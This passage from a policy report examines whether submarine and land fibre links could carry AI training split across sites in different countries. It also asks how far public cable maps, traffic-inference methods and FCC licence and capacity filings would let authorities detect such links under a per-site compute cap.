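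Whether the routes could carry synchronous training is less certain and depends largely on who is doing it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon lead a group of content and cloud companies that accounts for at least 80 per cent of the bandwidth in use across the Atlantic and the Pacific. Any of the four could find 1.6 terabits per second mostly by giving one internal job priority over others. If no seller on the route had four spare 400-gigabit wavelengths, a company that has to lease capacity could wait months for SLTE to be installed on free fibre, or years for a new cable.

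That company could instead lease a wavelength on each of four cables and divide the updates between them, although every exchange would then take as long as the slowest path. It would want some spare capacity anyway, since a synchronous run stops when its link fails. It could also compress the updates, or exchange them every 10 steps instead of every step, which would cut the average rate to 160 gigabits per second.

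A cable shortage would matter more for larger models. Training a model with ten trillion parameters and 10-second steps would require 16 terabits per second, about three-quarters of one of Meridian's fibre pairs, before any allowance for peaks. A company might then need a pair or two to itself, on a route where others reserve pairs years ahead. The shortage would probably only delay the training, raise its cost or lead the company to switch to low-communication methods. A government could therefore rely on scarce capacity to prevent training across two sites only if the company were unwilling to use those methods, which Google has already published.

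### Fibre across land borders

Land routes can hold far more fibre than submarine cables. The amplifiers in a submarine cable run on electricity sent from the shore through the cable, which limits current designs to about 24 fibre pairs. On land, electricity is available along the route, and conduits can hold thousands of pairs, according to Miller. SUBCO's APX East submarine cable will have 16 pairs, while Telecompaper's *Subco announces 850km fibre route between Sydney and Melbourne* gives a minimum of 96 for the company's new land route. At 21 terabits per second per pair, 96 pairs would carry about 2,000 terabits per second, four times as much as EXA Meridian.

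Distance makes the bigger difference. WhiteFiber's two linked data centres, which reportedly work as one cluster, are only 83 kilometres apart. Their link would use more than a quarter of Meridian's capacity, but only about seven fibre pairs of a 96-pair land route. A per-site cap is weakest when two sites are this close on either side of a border, because a company may be able to train across them almost as it would inside one building, without low-communication methods and their uncertain effect on the model.

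The Nordic countries are the clearest European example. AI companies go there for electricity, and Techzine's *EU data center market has been overloaded for five years* cites an analyst who says a significant part of Europe's new AI contracts are going to Scandinavia. TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) gives the region 49 per cent of European data centres, up from under 10 per cent in 2024. That figure makes sense only as a share of new leases, since nobody could have built that many data centres in two years.

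Two of its borders already have AI sites of a single company on both sides:

- **Denmark and Sweden.** CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, has opened most of a planned 22.5 megawatts in Copenhagen and also has data centres in Sweden and Norway. Copenhagen is less than 30 kilometres from Malmö, the nearest large Swedish city, and light covers that distance in about 0.15 milliseconds.
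- **Sweden and Finland.** NexGen Cloud, a British company in the same business, has a full site in Falkenberg, on Sweden's west coast, and is opening one in Oulu, in northern Finland, with 8 megawatts at first. They are about 1,100 kilometres apart in a straight line. A route entirely on land has to go round the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia, perhaps 1,600 kilometres, which is still only a quarter of the transatlantic distance.

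These sites are small. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the hypothetical 90,000-chip site described at the start would need about 135 megawatts, six times what CoreWeave plans in Copenhagen. But the capacity of CoreWeave's network is already of the right order of magnitude. Each of its connection points has several encrypted 400-gigabit-per-second links, and four such links can carry 1.6 terabits per second. CoreWeave advertises the network for moving large datasets and reaching computing power in other regions, and nothing in its announcement suggests that it trains models across borders.

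Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor both have large clusters of data centres, and the strait between them is only about a kilometre wide at the causeway.

There appears to be no public count of the fibres crossing any of these borders, so domestic routes are the best guide to what a new crossing could hold. Zayo, an American land-fibre company, says its typical requirement has risen from 12–24 fibres to 48–72, mostly for traffic between data centres that train models. It also says new routes take two to four years to build. Bayliff finds that arranging four or five routes through remote parts of Finland often takes longer than landing a cable in Norway. A border crossing also needs permits on both sides.

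### What AI traffic consists of now

AI companies send three main kinds of traffic over international cables: requests and answers for users, copies of data and finished models, and possibly updates from pooled training. Nobody has published a measurement of the volume of each. Drawing on TeleGeography's research, Mauldin (2026) concludes in *Connecting the AI Revolution* that AI traffic cannot be separated from the rest. The nearest available figure is that content and cloud networks, a category that includes AI companies, accounted for 75 per cent of the international capacity in use in 2025. That is an upper limit on these companies' AI traffic, and probably far above the actual amount, because the same networks carry video, social media and ordinary cloud services. Mauldin warns against attributing the growth in demand to AI alone.

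The evidence on where AI work happens suggests that AI traffic today is mostly answers to users and copies of data and models, with little or no pooled training of frontier models. GLF, a forum of international carriers, argues in *Implications of a local internet* that large-scale training remains concentrated in a few places, while finished models are increasingly run elsewhere too. Its members sell international capacity and would gain from traffic between many sites, but its claim about training fits the fact that no frontier training run is known to have crossed a border. Google also moves computing jobs between data centres to wherever there is power, and a job that moves may need its data and model copied too. However, *The Impact of AI on Submarine Cable Networks* (Carlson, 2025) records that TeleGeography listed distributed training in early 2025 among the things that could increase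 demand for cables.

Cable companies' forecasts are much higher. SUBCO claimed in its announcement of APX East that 3 gigawatts of planned AI sites in Australia would need 100 to 200 terabits per second of international capacity to deliver "tokens to the world". The range is 75 to 150 in the version on its website, which matches the 25 to 50 terabits per gigawatt that Slattery quoted at the conference. SUBCO sells this capacity and has not explained how it arrived at either range.

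Text could account for very little of the 100 terabits per second. A token of text takes up about 4 bytes, so that rate is about 3 trillion tokens per second. Three gigawatts would power about 2 million chips, each of which would have to produce 1.5 million tokens per second. Even if addresses and formatting multiplied the bytes by ten, each chip would have to produce over 150,000 tokens per second, far more than chips manage with large models. Images, video and bulk copying would have to make up most of the traffic. SUBCO may be right that customers will want that much capacity, and Firmus has committed money to a similar figure, but a purchase shows how much capacity a company wants available and may be a poor guide to how much it will use.

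OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks between their most important data centres, according to Mauldin. These networks could carry training updates, but a company might also build them only to serve users and copy models reliably. Traffic totals would not show whether training updates were being sent. International bandwidth in use passed 6,400 terabits per second in 2024, and TeleGeography expects it to grow by 24 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035. One year's growth would be more than 1,500 terabits per second, nearly a thousand times what the synchronous exchange between two sites would add.

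## What public cable maps and registries record

Traffic totals do not show which cable might join two compute sites. Anyone looking for such a link would need a list of cables, ideally a registry. Strictly speaking, a registry is an official list of every item of a certain kind, with someone legally required to enter each item and keep its entry up to date. Spacecraft have a registry because states that have joined a UN convention must report the objects they launch into orbit. Submarine cables appear to have no worldwide equivalent. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives every state the right to lay cables on the bed of the high seas and does not require anyone to report them to an international body.

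Several kinds of record cover parts of what a registry would contain:

| Record | Who maintains it | Where the data come from | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial map | TeleGeography | Its analysts, cable operators and corrections from the public | None |
| Industry list | SubTel Forum, in its *Submarine Cable Almanac* | Interviews with industry leaders and its own database | None |
| Nautical chart | National charting offices, such as the UK Hydrographic Office | Government surveys and positions supplied by cable owners | Governments must provide charts for safe navigation |
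| Fishing-safety data | In Britain, the public body Seafish, together with cable owners | Cable owners | Mostly voluntary |
| Official register | National regulators, such as the FCC | Licence applications and legal declarations | Owners must apply, but only in that country |

Only official registers come close to the strict definition, and each covers a single country.

### TeleGeography's map

Researchers, journalists and organisations mostly start from TeleGeography's free map. The *Submarine Cable Map 2026* shows 694 cable systems and 1,893 landings that are active or under construction. For each cable, the online version gives the name, service date, length, owners, suppliers, website and landing points.

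Grace Hopper, a cable across the North Atlantic, is a typical entry. *Calypso's Voyage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of its record, which lists Google as the sole owner, September 2022 as the service date and 7,191 kilometres as the length. The cable connects the northeastern United States with Spain and with Bude, in south-west England. The American company SubCom supplied it.

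TeleGeography's free map does not give a cable's capacity or number of fibre pairs. The company keeps those figures for subscribers, because its analysts have to ask operators for new ones every year. Some of the missing facts are public elsewhere. Google, for example, announced that its Grace Hopper cable has 16 fibre pairs. The map also leaves out the location of the terminal equipment (SLTE), the land fibre beyond the beach and everyone who uses the cable without owning it. Users can't search the map by owner, so someone who wanted a list of Google's cables would have to click through the systems one at a time or find the list elsewhere.

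The lines on the map are stylised. TeleGeography draws them in Adobe Illustrator so that readers can follow each cable between landing points, and real cables on similar routes often lie much closer together than the map shows. Wang and colleagues compared the drawn routes of 14 cables with the real routes published by the network operator Arelion. The largest error was 1,504 kilometres on a cable of about 20,000 kilometres, or 7.5 per cent, which would change the round-trip time by 15 milliseconds. The drawn routes are therefore accurate enough to estimate delay, but not to locate a cable on the seabed.

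A cable's listed length can also be longer than the route between two of its landing points. Indigo-West, which links Australia, Indonesia and Singapore, has a listed length of 4,600 kilometres. That is the distance from Australia to Singapore, but data going from Australia to Indonesia travel only 3,400 kilometres. A researcher who used the listed length for sites in Australia and Indonesia would overestimate the round-trip time by 12 milliseconds.

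TeleGeography has no duty to list every cable or to keep its map free. It used to publish the underlying data on GitHub, but has stopped maintaining that copy and now sells an annual licence. Wang and colleagues needed a contract to get current routes, and it forbids them to republish the detailed records of who holds rights in which cable. An inspectorate that relied on the same database would also be a customer, and might be unable to show its evidence to other treaty parties.

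### How independent the other records are

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also has a map of submarine cables. According to ITU's *BBMaps*, its cable entries include name, length, owners, service date and capacity. TeleGeography's free map doesn't include capacity. The ITU map also shows fibre on land, internet exchanges and some data centres. However, an older ITU flyer, *Interactive Transmission Map*, credits TeleGeography for the submarine cable data. If ITU still uses TeleGeography's data, a cable missing from one map will probably be missing from the other.

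The ITU researches land networks itself, which makes its map more useful for sites on either side of a land border. Each link on the map has a label giving its validation status, according to an ITU user guide. "Green", for example, means that the network operator or a government deliberately made the information public and that it is current and correct. But the map is meant to help countries extend internet access, and nothing obliges an operator to reveal a private link.

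The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an association of cable owners, suppliers and governments, displays TeleGeography's map in *Global submarine cable systems* instead of publishing its own. It describes the map as showing the "majority" of international cables, and tells anyone planning work at sea to contact charting authorities, telecom companies and government agencies first. Its staff may also help identify the cables in a particular area if they are given the coordinates and a description of the work.

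SubTel Forum's almanac is a better check, since its staff compile their own database of more than 500 current and planned systems. The fields in issue 56 include fibre pair count, system cost and installer. But both SubTel Forum and TeleGeography depend heavily on what cable companies choose to tell them.

Nautical charts help ships avoid anchoring on cables, so they show a cable's position far more accurately than TeleGeography's map does, but usually not its owner or capacity. Coverage is best near the coast and often thins out in deep water, where anchors and nets can't reach. Fishing-safety data serve a similar purpose. In Britain, skippers can load cable positions from Seafish's Kingfisher service straight into their boats' plotters.

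Australia's official maps of its cable protection zones have legal force. The communications regulator established three zones in 2007, one off Perth and two off Sydney. Wang and colleagues count 23 cables and 18 landing points in them. The regulator restricts anchoring and some kinds of fishing in the zones, so it has to publish their exact boundaries. The maps do not show cables that land elsewhere in Australia.

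### Whether a company could hide a new cable

Keeping a new ocean cable out of all these records would be difficult. One ship has to survey the route, and another then has to lay thousands of kilometres of cable, which only a few dozen ships in the world are equipped to do. Large ships normally broadcast their positions by radio, so anyone with a commercial tracking service can watch one move slowly across an ocean. Four companies (SubCom, Alcatel Submarine Networks, NEC and HMN Tech) have supplied most long cables. The cable also has to come ashore at both ends, which usually requires permits from several agencies, some of which consult the public.

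Owners also have a strong reason to publicise a cable's position. Fishing and dragged anchors cause two-thirds of cable faults, according to TeleGeography, and crews can't avoid a cable they don't know about. Even companies that build cables for their own use have the same reason. The Australian government announced larger protection zones off Sydney in October 2025, and Wang and colleagues cite a trade report that Google had asked for the change.

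The case is weaker for short cables. A smaller ship can lay a cable across a strait in a few days, and a willing government could issue the permits quietly. Military cables are the clearest exception. In the 1950s the US Navy began laying a network of cables and underwater microphones to track Soviet submarines, and it officially acknowledged the system only in 1991. A government could use similar secrecy to help a company evade a per-site cap, although a cable between two countries would normally require both governments to cooperate.

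Public lists can also be out of date. A planned cable appears on a commercial map only after someone announces it or an analyst hears of it. Retired cables drop out of TeleGeography's count of active systems, though many stay on the seabed. Ships have lifted some and laid them again on other routes. Charts often still mark disused cables because an anchor can catch on them.

A company that wanted to hide a cross-border training link would have little reason to lay a secret cable, because it could lease capacity in one that already appears on public maps.

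### Matching internet traffic to cables

Some researchers have tried to infer from outside the networks which traffic uses which cable. They rely on traceroute, a standard tool that sends test packets towards an internet address and records which routers respond along the way and how long each response takes. The output lists router addresses but does not identify the cables.

Ramanathan and Abdu Jyothi (2023), in *Nautilus*, used more than 100 million traceroutes to fill that gap. Their software treats each pair of neighbouring routers as a link and works as follows:

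1. It looks up both routers in eleven services that estimate the location of an internet address.
2. It discards any location that would require data to travel faster than light does in glass. Most of the services placed one router in the United States, for example, but its answers arrived too quickly for it to be anywhere but near Taiwan.
3. If the link could cross water, the software searches for cable landing points within 500 kilometres of each router, and up to 1,000 kilometres if it finds no match.
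4. It scores the possible cables. Agreement among the location services counts for 50 per cent, distance to the landing points for 40 per cent, and a match between the router's network and the cable's owner for 10 per cent.

Ownership counts for so little because public lists of owners are incomplete and most networks lease their capacity.

Nautilus matched 82 per cent of the links that might run under the sea to at least one possible cable, and 54 per cent of those to exactly one. An airstrike in Yemen in January 2022 provided a good test because it disabled two cables for four days. Of the links Ramanathan and Abdu Jyothi had assigned to those cables, 106 appeared in traceroutes before the outage, 5 during it and 93 afterwards.

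Another test of Nautilus used traceroutes designed to cross particular cables. Its top-ranked cable was the expected one for 77 per cent of 328 links, and a lower-ranked one matched for another 19 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary links is probably lower, because the test used measuring devices near landing points, on networks whose operators owned the cable, and Nautilus gives extra weight to both features.

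Parallel cables make it harder to identify which cable data travel through. In *Disjoint in Name Only*, Sahoo and Acharya (2026) examined 68 cable systems on twelve intercontinental routes. Depending on the route, between 31 and 100 per cent of cable pairs had landing points in the same 25-kilometre stretch of coast. Knowing roughly where data leave land therefore often leaves several possible cables. Sahoo and Acharya also tested whether networks that depend on the same cable drop off the internet's routing tables in the same minute when it breaks. None of the 12 pairs they monitored did, while randomly shifted data produced such coincidences 44 per cent of the time.

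Calypso, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, adds information that the public doesn't have. It uses a TeleGeography database of which companies own, lease or hold indefeasible rights of use in which cables, and it can trace a path through several cables in a row. Operators confirmed 56 of its 66 results and declined to comment on the other ten. However, the method is only as complete as the database. Data made the round trip between Tokyo and London in about 200 milliseconds, compared with 260 to 300 by submarine routes, because it took a land route across Russia that was missing from the team's data. Researchers who can measure the delay on a path can thus find gaps in a map.

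An outsider usually can't send test packets over a private link. The 400-gigabit wavelength in the earlier example carries only the AI company's packets between its own two sites, so a researcher's traceroute would not reveal that it exists.

Networks that carry public traffic can also hide their routes. Many use tunnels, which make two distant routers look like neighbours. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) lists routers hidden in tunnels and private links among the reasons traceroute gives no physical path. Calypso can sometimes reconstruct what lies inside a tunnel, but only when it can observe both ends. Ramanathan and Abdu Jyothi asked roughly a dozen large internet providers for their real routes, and the only two that replied refused because the information was too sensitive.

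These methods can detect some cloud company links. Nautilus matched one link between two Google routers, on a path from Taiwan to Los Angeles, to two cables that Google partly owns. However, the match concerns public traffic and provides no information about the other wavelengths in those cables.

The methods also do not measure traffic volume. Wang and colleagues rank cables by the share of traceroutes that cross them, so a synchronous training run could fill four wavelengths without changing the ranking. Transatlantic cables rank highest worldwide mainly because most of the measuring devices are in Europe and the United States.

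| Question about a cable | Best source | How far it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | TeleGeography's map, checked against nautical charts | Well for long commercial cables, less well for short or very new ones, poorly for military ones |
| Where does it land? | TeleGeography's map and national permits | To the nearest town, but not as far as the SLTE or a compute site |
| Where does it lie? | Nautical charts and fishing-safety data | Well near the coast, less well in deep water |
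| Who owns it? | TeleGeography's map and landing licences | Usually well, though the map does not give each owner's share |
| Who uses it? | TeleGeography's paid database and, for public internet traffic, the method of Wang and colleagues | Partly, with large gaps for private networks |
| How much could it carry? | SubTel Forum's almanac, the ITU's map and company announcements | Usually the design capacity only |
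| How much does it carry? | The companies that run the SLTE | Rarely in public |
| What is the traffic for? | The companies that send it | Not in any public record |

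## What a United States landing licence reveals

Anyone who wants to land or operate a submarine cable in the United States needs a landing licence from the government. Applicants must describe the cable and name its owners, and much of the file is public. The file can be better evidence than a commercial map, because applicants have a legal duty to supply the facts. A company that makes materially false statements about national security in connection with a licence also risks being refused another.

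### The law and the security review

The licence requirement comes from the Cable Landing License Act of 1921. In 1920 the US Navy had stopped Western Union from landing a cable at Miami without the president's permission, and a federal court then refused to back the government because no statute gave the president power over cable landings. Congress passed the Act to provide that power. The president may refuse or revoke a licence to protect American interests abroad or national security. In 1954 President Eisenhower delegated these powers to the FCC in Executive Order 10530, but the FCC still needs the State Department's approval before it grants or revokes a licence.

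The federal rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, cover any submarine cable between a foreign country and the United States, including Alaska, Hawaii and the territories. They also cover domestic cables to or between those places, and other domestic cables that run more than 12 nautical miles out to sea. SUBCO's planned cable from Sydney to Japan would therefore need an American licence if it lands on Guam, a US territory. A cable between Denmark and Sweden would not need one, and the same is true of a cable from Canada to Europe, even if an American data centre connected to it over land fibre.

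More than 90 cable systems connect the United States to the world, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). That is about an eighth of the systems on TeleGeography's map.

A committee of government departments, known informally as Team Telecom, advises the FCC on security. The attorney general chairs it, and the secretaries of defence and homeland security are the other permanent members. Team Telecom can recommend that the FCC refuse a licence, or grant it only if the company accepts a mitigation agreement, which sets out security duties. In June 2026 the FCC was still referring every submarine cable application to Team Telecom (FCC, 2026).

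### An application in the public file

On 30 July 2025 Telxius Cable USA, the American arm of a Spanish cable company, applied to land and operate the CELIA cable. According to the FCC's *Non-Streamlined Submarine Cable Landing License Applications Accepted For Filing* (2026), Team Telecom reported on 29 December that it was conducting its initial review and asked the FCC to wait for the result. The FCC published its notice on 2 January 2026 and gave the public 14 days to respond.

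Team Telecom has 120 days for an initial review and can add a 90-day second assessment. Counted from its letter, those periods would end in late April and late July 2026, so the process could take a year from filing without anyone missing a deadline.

The notice names the applicant and the cable, and gives the file number and the status of the review. Details of the cable should be in the application, which the FCC files under that number in its online system. When Telxius applied, the FCC required applicants to describe the cable and its capacity, identify its landing points and list its owners with their shares and voting interests. Applicants also had to state whether they would operate the cable as common carriers, which offer capacity to customers generally, or as private operators, which choose their customers and negotiate each deal.

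The hypothetical cable from the first section shows how much such a file could reveal. Four carriers own the cable equally. One of them has granted an IRU over a fibre pair to a network operator, which leases a wavelength to an AI company.

| Part of the application | Entry for the hypothetical cable | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | The four carriers | The network operator and the AI company |
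| Owners of the cable | 25 per cent each | Who uses each carrier's fibre pairs |
| Owners of the applicants | Anyone with at least 10 per cent of a carrier | Smaller shareholders |
| Landing points | One in each country | The two compute sites |
| Description | 16 fibre pairs, 384 terabits per second | How much capacity is lit or in use |
| Basis of operation | Private | The names of customers |

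A company generally has to become a licensee if it controls a US landing station, or if it owns or controls at least 5 per cent of a cable system and uses its US landing points. The 5 per cent threshold matters more as cables gain fibre pairs. One pair is 6.25 per cent of a 16-pair cable but only about 4.2 per cent of a 24-pair cable such as EXA Meridian. If ownership were divided in proportion to fibre pairs, a company could own a whole Meridian pair without needing a licence, though it might still appear in the application's list of owners. In its draft of the June 2026 order, the FCC acknowledged that the threshold leaves a gap in its knowledge of who owns and controls cables.

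Applicants also need not name shareholders below the 10 per cent threshold. In 2024 the FCC proposed lowering the threshold to 5 per cent. Several commenters criticised the proposal, and the June 2026 draft still used 10 per cent.

### Locations that the FCC withholds

The FCC recently began collecting much more precise information about where cables run. Companies that held a licence on 8 July 2026 had until 8 September to file a "route position list" for each cable, unless they obtained a waiver. The FCC's *The Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions for the Route Position* (2026) requires the distances between positions and coordinates for the entire system, including the foreign part. Licensees also give water and burial depths where they have them.

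The list covers the beach manhole, the landing station and, further inland, the place where the SLTE is located "and/or from where it is operated". For the hypothetical cable, a complete list would include the commercial data centres that house the network operator's equipment, and might include the office in a third country that controls the equipment.

The FCC withholds from the public the exact location of the cable's approach to shore, the beach manhole, the landing station and the SLTE. A licensee can also ask for confidential treatment of its route list, but must then file a redacted version for the public. The obvious reason is that a precise list of landing sites would help a saboteur. This secrecy does little harm to research on the sea route, which nautical charts already show. But researchers lose the inland locations, which charts leave out and which would be more useful for tracing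 a cable to a compute site.

Even the unredacted lists may be incomplete. The FCC doesn't yet know how many companies own or run SLTE on the cables it has licensed, so it cannot be sure that a licensee has listed every customer's equipment.

The public part of the record is also awkward to search. Until the FCC updates its online forms, applicants have to submit the newly required information as attachments, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions for New Submarine Cable Rules* (2026). Existing licensees file their updates under each cable's number. A researcher comparing all 90 or so systems would have to open each file and read the documents.

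### The August 2025 order

The route lists come from FCC 25-49, an order that the FCC adopted in August 2025 as the first comprehensive revision of the cable rules since 2001. The order defines a submarine cable system as the cable and everything that supports its operation from end to end, up to and including the SLTE, so the licence file can now extend farther inland.

Much of the order concerns foreign adversaries, which are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela. The FCC now presumes that it should refuse an application from a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. It presumes the same for companies on its Covered List of suppliers whose equipment or services it considers a security risk, and for any cable that would land in a foreign-adversary country. An applicant can try to overcome the presumption. Licensees may not sign a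 new IRU or capacity lease that would let a company under a foreign adversary's control install, own or manage SLTE on a cable landing in the United States.

Among existing licensees, only those with such ties, or with a cable that lands in a foreign-adversary country, have to file an annual report on the cable's ownership and operation. A company training a model across sites in the United States and China might therefore be using a cable with an annual report on file. If its second site were in Denmark, the cable would probably have no such report, although the company could use the link in the same way to split training between sites under a per-site cap.

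The order also provides for a one-time information collection in which all licensees will have to identify the companies that own or operate SLTE on their cables. They will also have to describe each company's role, including capacity, use of the light spectrum and the lighting of fibre. The answers could identify some companies that control part of a cable without owning any of it, but a company that only leases a working wavelength would not necessarily appear.

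Some of these requirements took effect in November 2025. The rules on application contents, foreign-adversary reports and circuit capacity reports took effect on 8 July 2026, according to the FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026). The one-time collection was still unfinished in August 2026, when INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association of network companies, urged the FCC to complete it before adding related requirements.

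### Annual capacity reports

Circuit capacity reports are closer to a record of who holds capacity than licence applications are. Every cable landing licensee and every common carrier with capacity on a cable must report its holdings each year. Licensees also used to report the total capacity of each cable, but the 2025 order abolished that report. The remaining Capacity Holder Report covers both domestic and international cables and now includes some information about the filer's submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE).

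Under the FCC's earlier instructions, a company counted the capacity it owned, added what it had obtained from others through IRUs and leases between carriers, and subtracted what it had granted to others in the same ways. It then stated how much of the resulting total it had activated. On the hypothetical cable, each carrier owns four fibre pairs, or 96 terabits per second. The carrier that granted an IRU over one pair would report 72 terabits per second, and the network operator, if it is a common carrier, would report 24.

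The AI company would not file a report, because it is neither a licensee nor a common carrier. Its wavelength of 400 gigabits per second is about 1.7 per cent of the network operator's 24 terabits, and the operator's report would not need to identify it separately. A new training run on that wavelength would not change any reported figure, because the reports cover rights to capacity, not traffic.

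According to Akin, the June 2026 order would also require companies that operate SLTE under its new blanket licence to file capacity reports. The network operator would then have to report even if it were not a common carrier, but the AI company still would not have to.

Outsiders see much less than the FCC does. In the past, the FCC has published capacity totals for broad regions, such as the Atlantic and the Pacific, without giving each company's holdings. These totals can't help anyone trace a link between two sites. Team Telecom's member departments are the most likely to receive the individual reports. In 2024 the FCC asked for comments on making capacity data easier to share with other federal agencies, and in its June 2026 draft it promised rules for sharing information with agencies that protect cables. An agency that already suspected a particular network operator could use the individual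 reports to see which cables that operator held capacity on.

### The fast track

In June 2026 the FCC adopted a second order, FCC 26-42, which sets up a fast track for companies that Team Telecom has already examined. An applicant that meets ten security standards would normally avoid another referral. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* and Akin both list the standards as adopted. The applicant has to certify that:

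1. It holds a licence that the FCC granted after 27 November 2020 with a mitigation agreement attached, and has no new shareholder with 10 per cent or more since its last review. From 2028, the earlier licence must be no more than five years old but may itself have come through the fast track.
2. No company under a foreign adversary's control owns even a small share of the cable, and the applicant has no financing, partnership or merger with such a company that could affect the cable.
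3. None of its senior officials is under a foreign adversary's control or will work on the cable from a foreign-adversary country.
4. It will forbid its customers, and their customers in turn, to make deals that would let a company under a foreign adversary's control install, own or manage SLTE on the cable.
5. It will report its IRUs, capacity leases and similar arrangements to the FCC and Team Telecom within 60 days of starting service, and then every year.
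6. The cable will not connect directly to one that a company under a foreign adversary's control owns or operates, or that lands in a foreign-adversary country.
7. It will follow enhanced standards of cybersecurity and physical security.
8. It will report certain security incidents in writing within 72 hours.
9. It will put stricter controls on physical and electronic access to the cable system.
10. It will accept continuing monitoring and inspection by the FCC and Team Telecom.

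Akin reads the shareholder condition in the first standard as applying only to foreign shareholders. The 4 June draft of that standard required a mitigation agreement less than five years old, which would have excluded a company with an agreement from January 2021. Under the adopted text, that company can qualify until the end of 2027.

Companies have good reason to accept these conditions, because a full review can take 210 days, while Team Telecom has only 30 days to object to a fast-track application. According to Greenberg Traurig, Team Telecom may object only in narrow and compelling circumstances.

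The fifth standard is the most useful for tracing cross-border links because it covers capacity contracts directly. But only companies that choose the fast track and qualify for it have to report. Others can still go through the ordinary review, and the FCC's adoption of the order does not by itself extend the reporting duty to cables already in service.

Subleases could also go unreported. The fourth standard explicitly covers customers of customers, whereas both law firms describe the fifth as covering only the applicant's own arrangements. If the hypothetical cable had gone through the fast track, the carriers would report the network operator's IRU but might never learn of the AI company's lease, which is with the network operator. A cloud company that used its own cable for its own training traffic might have no lease or IRU to report.

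Outsiders will probably not be able to read these reports either. Both law firms name only the FCC and Team Telecom as recipients, and neither mentions publication. The reports would contain customers' names and perhaps the terms of their contracts, which companies often ask the FCC to keep confidential.

None of this had started by early October 2026. The draft put the fast track's certifications in section 1.40001 of the rules and its continuing duties in section 1.70007(ii). The FCC (2026) has delayed both sections indefinitely and must announce a date before they can take effect. Some definitions and a few other provisions took effect on 25 September. Reports on new cables will take time to arrive even after the fast track opens. If EXA Meridian used it and started service on schedule in the last quarter of 2029, its first report would be due around the beginning of 2030.

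### Whether anyone has to say what the traffic is for

No published FCC requirement appears to make a licensee or capacity holder disclose what computation its traffic serves. The filings cover ownership, location, capacity, equipment and security. In 2024 the FCC invited comments on collecting more detailed information about the "ownership, control, and use" of cables, but the reports it later adopted cover who holds capacity and who runs the equipment. Nothing in its summaries suggests that a capacity holder must separate model training from other traffic, such as video or backups.

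The FCC mentions AI in both orders, mainly as a reason to build cables quickly. The June 2026 draft also links growing demand to security risks, citing a January letter from the AI company Anthropic. The measures that follow are about foreign control of cables and equipment.

Team Telecom may know more about what some cables are used for than the public file shows. Applicants with a foreign shareholder of 10 per cent or more send their answers to standard questions directly to the committee. The committee could also ask about a particular use of a cable during a review, and could require further reporting in a mitigation agreement. There is no public sign that it has asked about AI training.

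The FCC might be able to add such a question, since the 1921 Act lets it attach security conditions to a licence. Requiring a licensee's customers to answer it would be harder. INCOMPAS (2025) argued that the Act covers companies that land or operate cables, not those that only lease capacity or hold an IRU. The FCC has since claimed authority over companies that own or operate SLTE, but the AI company in the example does neither. The FCC would probably have to ask the licensee, which would then have to ask its customers.

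This has some precedent. The June 2026 order requires licensees to keep companies on the Covered List out of certain deals further down the chain, and Akin reports that the FCC expects "substantial due diligence". INCOMPAS objects to making licensees police other companies in a similar way. Cost is a weaker objection. According to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2026), the FCC estimates that the entire June order will cost $28.5 million once and $10.7 million a year, so one more line on a form would add little.

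The answer would be much harder to check. If the AI company said its wavelength carried backups, the network operator would see a steady flow of encrypted data that might be backups or training updates. An inspector would need records from the compute sites to tell the difference.

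## Landing permits outside the United States and cables across land borders

Most of the world's submarine cables never land in the United States, so the FCC has no file on them. When a cable does land there, a different government decides whether to permit the landing at the other end. No international body licenses cables, so anyone looking for records of a link between Australia and Japan, for example, has to ask each country separately.

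### What the law of the sea allows

Two treaties contain most of the international law on submarine cables, according to the legal scholar Davenport (2010). The first, from 1884, mainly protects cables from damage. Under the second, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a coastal state's power over cables depends on where they lie.

A coastal state's power over cables is greatest in its territorial sea, where it is sovereign up to 12 nautical miles from its coastal baseline. *Submarine Cables*, from the US ocean agency NOAA, notes that a state may make laws there to protect cables. The continental shelf lies beyond the territorial sea and is the part of the seabed whose minerals and other resources belong to the coastal state. Article 79 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, reproduced in *Article 76* from the Philippine maritime institute IMOA, entitles every state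 to lay cables on any country's shelf. The coastal state may take reasonable measures to explore the shelf and use its resources, but otherwise may not impede cable-laying.

Article 79 also preserves the coastal state's right to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea. A government can therefore ask for information most easily when a cable lands. If countries agreed on a per-site cap, each could require a cable's owners to disclose the cable's users before bringing it ashore. A country would have no comparable power over a cable that only crossed its continental shelf, even if it had joined the agreement.

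National laws do not always follow these limits. UNCLOS requires the coastal state's consent to the course of a pipeline on its continental shelf, but not of a cable. Brazil's 1993 law, included in a collection of national rules by the International Law Association (ILA), requires the government's consent for both. Special rules also apply in some narrow waters, and ILA's *Submarine Cables and Pipelines under International Law* (2026) deals separately with straits and the waters between the islands of archipelagic states.

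Australia changed its law after a similar difficulty. Its rules used to require a permit for any cable a carrier wanted to install in Australian waters. The Australian Communications and Media Authority reviewed those rules and advised the government to remove any potential inconsistency with UNCLOS (ACMA, 2010). The *Telecommunications Legislation Amendment (Submarine Cable Protection) Act 2014* then limited the rules to certain cables connected to places in Australia.

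### Permits that concern the seabed

In the United Kingdom, the main permit for a cable at sea is an environmental permit called a marine licence. The Marine Management Organisation (MMO) issues it in England and Natural Resources Wales in Wales. According to the MMO's *Apply to lay cables*, a company needs a licence to lay a cable within 12 nautical miles of the coast. If the cable is international, the MMO must grant the licence but can attach conditions.

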